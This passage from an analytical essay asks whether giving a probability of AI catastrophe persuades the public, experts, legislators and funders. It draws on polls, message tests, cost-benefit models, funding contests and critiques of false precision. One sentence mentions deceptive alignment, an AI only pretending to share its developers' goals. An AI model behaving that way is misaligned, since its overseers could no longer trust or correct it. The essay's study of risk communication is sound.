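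It was also the only argument that contained a probability. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, the argument is that the median members of relevant expert groups often give "substantial credence (e.g. 0.4% to 5%)" to extinction or similar disempowerment. A commenter quotes the poll's version as giving a single figure, 5%, instead of a range. Either way, the probability was lower than most participants' own estimates.

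Several readers of the results suggested that anchoring explains the failure. Suppose three participants start at 2%, 11% and 40%, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the experts' 5%.

| Before | After reading "5%" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.75% | +0.75 |
| 11% | 9.5% | −1.5 |
| 40% | 31.25% | −8.75 |

The mean falls from about 17.7% to 14.5%. The argument was meant to show that experts are worried, but most of these participants learned that experts are less worried than they themselves were. The poll can't show whether participants anchored on the figure or sensibly deferred to experts, but either way the figure would have moved people in the opposite direction from what an advocate would want.

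Someone could test this explanation with the data AI Impacts published. If it is right, people's estimates should have moved toward 5% after they read the expert argument, whether they started above or below it. A commenter on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* also suggested testing quotes from individuals with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton. If readers are moving toward the figure they see, a higher figure should raise their estimates.

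A rival explanation is that people don't find expert opinion persuasive on this subject. Under *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, LessWrong readers voted on whether each argument was compelling, and expert opinion came last there too. When one reader expressed surprise at this in the comments, others replied that AI experts had a poor forecasting record, that their answers changed with the wording of the question, and that "experts think this" doesn't explain why AI would be dangerous. The voters were judging the argument rather than revising an estimate, so anchoring doesn't easily explain their votes. But they already knew the subject well and needed an expert's opinion much less than the public does.

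The poll is too small to show which of these explanations is right. With 500 people and eleven arguments, about 45 people read each argument. If they behaved like the whole sample, about nine of the 45 raised their estimate and seven lowered it. If two of those nine had lowered their estimates instead, more people would have lowered than raised them, so the ranking of the arguments could easily come out differently in another poll.

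Other results from the poll also suggest caution, because a high rating for a warning is poor evidence that the warning changed what anybody thinks about AI. One of the eleven texts was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It had the third-smallest upward effect on estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Perhaps they judged it fairly as an argument about music. One participant rated an argument four out of five but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

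How the arguments were presented mattered more than which argument people read. In an early round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while seven raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Participants' initial estimates were also much lower when they answered by pressing a button for a range, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem normal. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found that the public's median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used a different format.

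### AI experts and a live audience

AI experts are even harder to persuade with a short text. For the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field recruited 111 people with experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

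Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so Field could reliably detect only a large effect. The experts rated Russell's text the most plausible. Some of their written objections were to forecasts that extend a trend, and one expert complained that the text's author "extrapolate[s] naively from a graph". These objections slightly support the view that numbers give sceptical readers something to attack, although an expert who dislikes the conclusion could find something to attack in any text.

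A live event in March 2026 produced a clearer change. Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then answered a moderator's counterarguments and the audience's questions for most of an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, compares the answers 89 people gave in surveys before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The views of people who knew less about the subject shifted more.

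| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so some of these people might have changed their answers just because they had to answer twice. In the AI Impacts poll, 35% of people changed their estimate after reading a few lines of text, close to the 39% at Harvard. But random changes should go both ways, and at Harvard 29 people moved up while six moved down, so the event probably did change some answers.

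It's less clear how much the talk changed beliefs. People who have just spent an hour with a speaker may want to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. The form also had only seven ranges, and the analysis used the middle of each, so a move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points. The pattern by familiarity has a weakness too, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they hadn't known much before.

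The audience's average confidence in its estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. A survey that collected only the probability estimates would have missed this change.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

A campaigner's choice of subject may matter more than the choice between a phrase and a percentage. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

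Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to connect an unprecedented disaster with their own lives. They also found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

This kind of test forces people to choose between messages, so it measures only relative strength, and a message that comes last can still persuade people. Because each theme had only three messages, one unpopular message could lower its average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports a similar preference in a much larger experiment, with more than 10,000 people, but adds that stories of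 future catastrophe did raise concern.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find the best theme for a campaign and didn't set out to compare warnings with and without a probability. Their result gives advocates reason to doubt that adding "10%" to an extinction message would make it as popular as a message about jobs, but it doesn't show whether the figure would help or hurt.

### An experiment that would isolate the number

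No published trial appears to vary only whether an AI risk message contains a probability. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises the closest experiment, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. But the dates didn't meaningfully change people's predictions of when job losses would happen or their support for government help such as retraining.

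That is some evidence that a startling date will not by itself change people's politics. But the experiment was about employment, and ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates it to March 2024, when 2026 was only two years away and most people had less experience of capable AI. It also compared one date with another, so it didn't test the effect of giving a number versus giving none.

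To settle the question, an experiment would have to give all readers the same warning, with the same author and reasons, and vary only one sentence. It would need at least five versions of that sentence.

| Sentence about the risk | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "AI could cause human extinction." | Shows what the argument does without a probability |
| "There is a serious chance that AI will cause human extinction." | Separates stating a probability from stating a number |
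| "There is about a 1% chance …" | Gives a figure below most readers' own estimates |
| "There is about a 10% chance …" | Gives a figure close to the public's median in the AI Impacts poll |
| "There is about a 50% chance …" | Gives a figure above most readers' own estimates |

Using three figures would separate the effect of having a number from the effect of its size. Any effect of having a number, such as more trust in the writer or worse memory for the reasons, should appear with all three. If readers move their estimates toward the figure they see, 1% should lower those estimates and 50% should raise them. Readers of the "serious chance" version would also say what percentage they thought the author meant, so the experimenters don't repeat the problem with "unlikely" in the hostage story.

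Asking readers for their p(doom) before they read the warning makes even those who get the version without a number think of one, so a random half of each group should skip that question. Asking afterwards is also unreliable, because people who have just read "10%" may type 10 without believing it. Better measures of belief would include how people rank AI among other dangers and whether they support a specific law. To measure quotation, the experimenters could ask readers a week later to explain the warning to a friend, then have people who don't know which version each reader saw count the reasons and check the figure. To measure use, they could give readers a small sum to keep or donate to work on AI safety.

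The sample would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, each version needs roughly

n = 16 ÷ d²

readers, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. An effect as large as the one among the Air University officials, about 0.5, would need only 64 readers per version. The 45 people who read each argument in the AI Impacts poll were enough to detect a difference of about 0.6, and hardly any message has an effect that big. A more realistic 0.1 would need 1,600 readers per version, or 8,000 for all five. That is fewer than the 10,000 people in the experiment on AI narratives, so the cost isn't prohibitive. The experimenters should also spread the readers across several different warnings, because Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser would have reached a much stronger conclusion about numbers if they had tested only the hostage rescue.

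## Putting a number before legislators, regulators and funders

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested officials on fictional missions. Legislators, regulators and grantmakers have heard actual estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, but they don't need one for every decision. A senator can decide whether AI risk deserves a hearing after being told only that the risk is "serious", but an economist working out how much to spend on reducing it needs a probability for the calculation.

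### The Senate forum of December 2023

At the eighth AI Insight Forum, on 6 December 2023, US senators met privately with outside experts to discuss the long-term risks of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 guests, including Yoshua Bengio, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and the venture capitalist Martin Casado.

According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened by asking all participants for their p(doom). The answers were "all over the place", and some declined to give one. One participant called it "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but wouldn't tell reporters his own figure.

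Neither of Senator Schumer's two statements gives a probability. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he calls for a discussion in "concrete and sober terms". In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he lists four points that he thinks everyone can accept. One is that research on alignment is key to reducing existential risk and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. A senator could support that whether they put the risk at 1% or 30%, so the group didn't have to agree on a probability first.

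Readers can also tell where some of the guests stood from their written statements, without needing a p(doom). In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, the policy analyst Hodan Omaar urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims".

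Schumer's question may have been more useful for guests with less obvious views. He said afterwards that some participants were less worried than he had expected, and the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* reported that he found the panel calmer than many experts who had spoken in public. He may have learned this from their numbers or from two hours of discussion. He published nothing that connects a particular answer to a decision about a bill.

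### Optimism at 15% and alarm at 10%

While Lina Khan led an agency that could regulate AI companies, she estimated a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe and called herself an optimist. AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, reports that this bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label "techno-optimist" for an estimate about a thousand times lower, roughly 0.015%.

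Khan could reasonably feel optimistic while putting the chance of catastrophe at 15%, since that leaves an 85% chance of avoiding it and other people say 50% or 90%. But a legislator who heard only her number would probably think she was worried, because it is three times the usual median estimate among AI researchers, which is 5%.

In September 2026 a lower figure caused far more alarm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger backed him and gave his own estimate of over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that people inside a lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while people outside compare it with the risks they accept from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. By that standard, both 10% and Khan's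 15% are intolerable.

The reactions show that a listener can't tell from a percentage alone whether the speaker means it as a warning. But the two estimates also differed in ways that could affect how people heard them. Hubinger specified that everyone would die and gave a deadline, and he worked for a company building the technology. Khan was answering an interviewer's question about "doom". Because of these differences, the reactions don't show how people respond to 10% and 15% in general.

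Narayanan and Kapoor say that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They point out that most people aren't trained to handle very small or very large numbers, and sort them into categories such as "insignificantly small". They see little reason to use a number if the speaker only wants to communicate that some experts are worried. This objection is weaker when someone calculates with the number, though Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such calculations for other reasons.

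### What cost-benefit analysis does with a probability

US agencies value safety rules using the "value of a statistical life", which comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so one death is expected. If each would pay $1,000 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. That is about the value the agencies use. At the same rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

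0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this calculation to AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, notes that $100,000 is more than a year's US economic output (GDP) per person, around $85,000. The calculation counts only people already alive, and it could not be done with "a serious chance" in place of 1%.

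The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how to do that. Jones therefore built a model in which a person with income *y* spends an amount *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

The first term is the enjoyment from what's left to consume. In the second term, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it comes later. More spending makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The best amount to spend is where another dollar would reduce enjoyment now by as much as it would raise the expected value of future life.

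In the model's main version, the danger comes once, in ten years, and has a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. The table shows the optimal spending in the model for different starting risks.

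| Chance of extinction with no spending | Recommended spending each year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

The model's recommendation also depends on how well safety spending works, which is uncertain too. If spending could remove only a fifth of the 1% risk, instead of half, the recommended amount would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, drawing the starting risk from between 0 and 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. A legislator using the model would need estimates of both the extinction risk and the effectiveness of safety spending, and p(doom) surveys provide only the first.

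The recommendations are hard to reconcile with the $100,000 that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or roughly $134,000 per person. In the model this reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%, and at $10 million per life that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If it included all ten years' costs, each recommendation in the table would apply to a risk ten times as high. The recommended spending would then be 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk and zero for a 1% risk. Readers could find this problem because Jones published the equations and inputs.

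In a 2024 paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones had also asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that people might accept relatively large risks if AI also helped them live longer. Someone could therefore use the same 5% to argue for spending heavily on safety or for going ahead with AI.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley defend standard cost-benefit analysis as a basis for government policy on catastrophes, and argue that it already supports spending much more than governments do. They object to arguing from longtermism, as some advocates do. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should count heavily in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now, and that democratic governments can't act on it.

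Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the method lets a guess have too much influence on policy. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development, and they think no such estimate is well-founded enough to make that policy legitimate. But a policy made without a stated number still depends on a guess. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if either the risk or the benefit of spending were tiny, without having to say which.

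### A prize for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made the best-documented attempt to tie spending to a probability. It published its probabilities for three claims and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them far enough.

| Claim | Fund's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
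|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either of the first two probabilities below 3% or above 75%. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest for the fund, wrote that better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. The probabilities were his own subjective ones, which he called "fair betting odds", and he did not claim that they came from a detailed model. He also invited entrants to give explicit probabilities and wanted good arguments for specific numbers.

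The thresholds show how much precision this funder thought it needed. An essay that persuaded the fund to raise its risk estimate from 15% to 20%, an increase of a third, wouldn't have earned the $500,000. Beckstead explained that large changes would have much clearer consequences for the fund's work and be easier to recognise.

The contest could have provided unusually good evidence about whether funders act on probability estimates, because the fund had said in advance which changes in probability would significantly alter its thinking. If an essay had persuaded the fund to lower its estimate from 15% to 5%, outsiders could have checked whether its grants changed. But FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

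Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor with $225,000 in prizes. It asked about AGI by 2043 and about catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, but set no thresholds. Its judges gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts. An essay could therefore do well without changing anyone's central estimate.

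The judges' own probabilities of catastrophe given AGI already ranged from about 5% to about 50%, which is wider than the 7% to 35% that would have earned a prize from the Future Fund. They all worked for the same funder, though some worked on global health. An organisation can evidently make grants on AI risk without its staff agreeing on a number, perhaps because they agree on which projects are worth funding.

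*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists Bates's essay among six winners from 135 entries. At least four of the winning essays challenged the case for near-term AI or for high risk. The title of one put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, at under 1% by default. Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its persuasion tournament, which the funder considered "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

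A funder that pays for results challenging its views is taking those results seriously. But the announcement doesn't report that any judge adopted a new probability or that the organisation changed a grant. It also warns that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion and that a different panel might have picked different winners.

### Whether the exact figure matters above 1%

Some people who worry about AI think that arguing over the exact number is mostly a waste of time. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem less likely than that to cause such a catastrophe. It argues that finding out where the true figure lies between 1% and 99% "doesn't change priorities much".

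Carlsmith's move from 5% to more than 10% supports this view. A forum question, *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, notes that it's unclear whether this changed any of his recommendations. The questioner asks whether decision makers need to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on, or its order of magnitude, and couldn't think of concrete examples.

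The argument works best for choosing which danger to prioritize. It still requires confidence that the risk is above 1%, and the persuasion tournament's two groups disagreed about that, putting the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and 3%. It also ranks dangers by size, but a funder needs to know what a grant would achieve. A grant that cuts a 2% risk by a tenth lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, as much as one that cuts a 20% risk by a hundredth.

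Decisions about drastic measures need a more exact figure. Suppose a government thinks that a long pause in AI development would remove the risk, but that the delay to medicine and economic growth would be as bad for the average person as a 3% chance of death. It should pause if the risk is 5% and carry on if it's 2%, although both are above 1%. Jones's model is also sensitive to the size of the risk once it includes all ten years of costs. The best amount to spend is nothing if the risk is 1% and a sixth of the economy if it's 10%. This is one reason the number is more controversial in debates about a ban than in debates about research grants.

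### How official documents treat the likelihood

Governments estimate the likelihood of some disasters. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its internal assessment of how likely the most serious risks are and how much harm they would do. In the 2023 edition, officials put each emergency in one of five probability bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%. These bands are more informative than "unlikely" and don't imply that anyone can tell 6% from 7%. According to the BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the 2026 edition rates both a pandemic and a failure of the water supply as highly likely and potentially catastrophic.

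In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a continuing problem rather than a single emergency. He also referred to the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which has a chapter on AI, and to a separate AI risk register kept by the science and technology department. The 2023 register had also discussed AI among the chronic risks but gave it no likelihood band.

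The new edition came out in July with seven additional risks. Defence Online (2026) reported that the changes reflect how AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. AI matters here because it makes other emergencies more likely. Planners can estimate how likely those emergencies are from past cases, but they have no past cases of losing control of AI.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs with the backing of more than 30 countries, describes expert opinion in words and gives no probability of its own. According to the 2026 edition, some experts find it implausible that people will lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe. A single figure would have been hard to agree on, but "likely enough to deserve attention" could describe the view of someone who puts the probability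 at 0.5% or at 50%.

The rules in US proposals to ban superintelligence don't depend on a probability either. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Reason*'s November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. A court would apply such a law by determining what a system can do, without needing proof that it had a 10% chance of killing everyone. Sanders also conveyed urgency without an estimate in a Senate speech in early December, when, *Newsweek* reported, he called AI a "national emergency".

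Probabilities can still help such a bill by making legislators pay attention. Axios described p(doom) in September as a "gut-level question for lawmakers" and reported that Sanders was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The article appeared within days of Hubinger's post, but Sanders had already proposed his ban by then, so Hubinger's 10% probably didn't prompt the proposal. The estimate could have made other senators more willing to attend the briefing or support the bill. Evidence for that would have to come from the senators themselves, for example if one who had opposed a ban cited the estimate as the reason for changing sides.

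## The charge of false precision and the replies to it

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are guesses, and that people trust them more than other guesses because a percentage looks calculated. They think no senator should change sides because of an estimate like Hubinger's. A writer can answer the usual complaint about false precision by changing "5.1%" to "about 5%", but Narayanan and Kapoor would object to "about 5%" too, because they see no evidence that favours it over 0.05%.

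Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers and companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments using them, because a government has to justify what it does. A gambler can accept or ignore a stranger's odds on the Kentucky Derby without hearing a reason, but a government that stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download owes an explanation to the people who lose by it. Citing a forecaster's 10% estimate doesn't provide that explanation, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it.

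### No past cases and no tested theory

Forecasters usually start by counting similar past events, which they call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer compares her with, but that is accurate enough to sell insurance. The choice is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent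 AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop. Estimates based on the human brain, like Cotra's, at best show when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

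Without cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer. One participant suggested that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

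Scott Alexander had already defended this kind of judgement in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He imagines a team of experts who study whether people can land on Mars by 2050. They have no formula, but they find serious flaws in all the planned rockets, and everyone would let them report that a landing is "very unlikely". Reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 is also very unlikely, so a listener will want to know how unlikely a Mars landing is. Alexander thinks a scale of 100 numbers conveys these differences better than an ever longer list of phrases. His argument implies that a team that may say "very unlikely" without a theory may also say "5%".

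Narayanan and Kapoor recommend Alexander's essay and largely agree with it. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and dispute only whether anyone knows enough about AI to give a useful one. Alexander's best example is Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters, giving a 17% chance that President Biden will be impeached. An oil trader who relied on Samotsvety's numbers would do better over many such questions than one who picked numbers at random. That is good evidence that informal judgement can produce useful probabilities, but it doesn't settle the dispute about AI, because it comes from questions whose answers are now known. Alexander, who puts the chance of AI destroying all humans before 2100 at 20%, agrees that people should be less sure of their probabilities about AI.

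Alexander also argues that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on probability* calls this idea insane, and it does cause problems. If someone is equally ignorant about whether AI will destroy the world, leave it much as it is or make it far richer, giving each outcome 50% adds up to 150%. But Alexander doesn't need the 50% rule, because he thinks nobody is that ignorant. People know that new technologies don't usually destroy the world, so they should start with a low probability, then raise it because AI is more dangerous than most new technologies. The hard part is deciding how far to raise it, and experts and superforecasters disagree about that.

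### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Forecasters who can't explain an estimate can still ask people to trust it because of their good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. If an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. They also use a calculation to argue that ordinary scoring can't identify which forecasters exaggerate rare risks.

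The calculation uses two common scores. The Brier score, which the tests on War College officials also used, is the squared error of a forecast, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens scores minus infinity.

Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and then by no more than one percentage point. F's average advantage per question is therefore tiny:

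- logarithmic score: 0.01² ÷ 4 = 0.000025
- Brier score: 0.01³ ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Luck affects the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that to be 95% sure that F comes out ahead, each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts (1 ÷ 0.01⁴) under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion (1 ÷ 0.01⁶) under the Brier score.

These huge numbers depend on F and G answering *different* questions. Most of the luck comes from ordinary questions, such as whether an event with a 50% chance happens. If F and G answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99 out of 100, so luck on those affects both equally and cancels out. The table shows roughly how many forecasts each would have to make. The top row contains Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, and the other rows change only which questions F and G answer.

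| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for F and G, with true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same questions for both, with true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 100,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions for both, with true probabilities below 1% | 1,000 | 800 |

An organiser could catch G even without F's help. Suppose G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. If her estimates were right, the chance that none of the events would happen would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if none happens, the organiser has good reason to think she exaggerates.

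Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable". A forecasting tournament could detect it with several hundred questions about very unlikely events that resolve within a year. But part of the objection still holds, because nobody could be sure that the winners' skill at those questions carried over to predicting human extinction.

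They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible, but their argument about scoring is weaker. They say that because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates so heavily, a forecaster who is very unsure should report a number toward the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 5.05%, which is the probability of the event given what she believes, not an exaggeration.

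Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom, so only overestimates need this scrutiny. That may be a good principle for governments, but it isn't evidence about how large the risk is.

### What listeners hear in "10%"

Other critics worry more about how a number affects the people who hear it. After Hubinger's post in September 2026, Shendruk compared p(doom) with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which come from more than a century of safety data. She called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and wrote that when a famous expert gives one, "We're being asked to trust the source, not the method." She doesn't think surveys help, because averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number.

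Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, thinks giving a number also makes the speaker look like an expert on a subject that has no experts. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) writes that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from a head of alignment science and assume it is an expert estimate. Epidemiologists forecasting COVID could study earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms, but researchers who forecast extinction by AI have nothing similar. Gold accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. He wants researchers to warn the public and explain how things could go wrong, but without "a made-up probability".

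Gold adds that Hubinger and Coxon each have less than ten years of professional experience. This objection is weak because a longer career wouldn't give them the missing data, and because Geoffrey Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, gives a similar figure. He usually says 10–20%, and has repeatedly called it a guess.

Geoffrey Hinton was originally reluctant to give a number. When an interviewer asked him in 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added only that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. In a later interview covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he put the chance of AI taking over at 10–20%, called this a "wild guess", and said the true figure was very likely between 1% and 99%. In August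 2026 he told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", Scribner reports. The next month he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026).

Hinton's position is consistent. He is sure that the risk isn't tiny but unsure how big it is. But "10–20%" sounds as if he knows how big it is. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that much of the AI industry runs on, took the estimate as a scientific claim and attacked it as one. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told the podcaster Ezra Klein, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

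Hinton answered in *The Guardian* in October that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), you wouldn't get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

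The car comparison also helps his critics, though. Someone who says a car has a 10% chance of rolling over has presumably seen crash data or tested the car, so the listener would be right to treat the number as a measurement. Shendruk and Gold complain that people hear p(doom) the same way. "This car has a serious chance of rolling over" would also keep most people out of the car, without suggesting that anyone had measured the risk.

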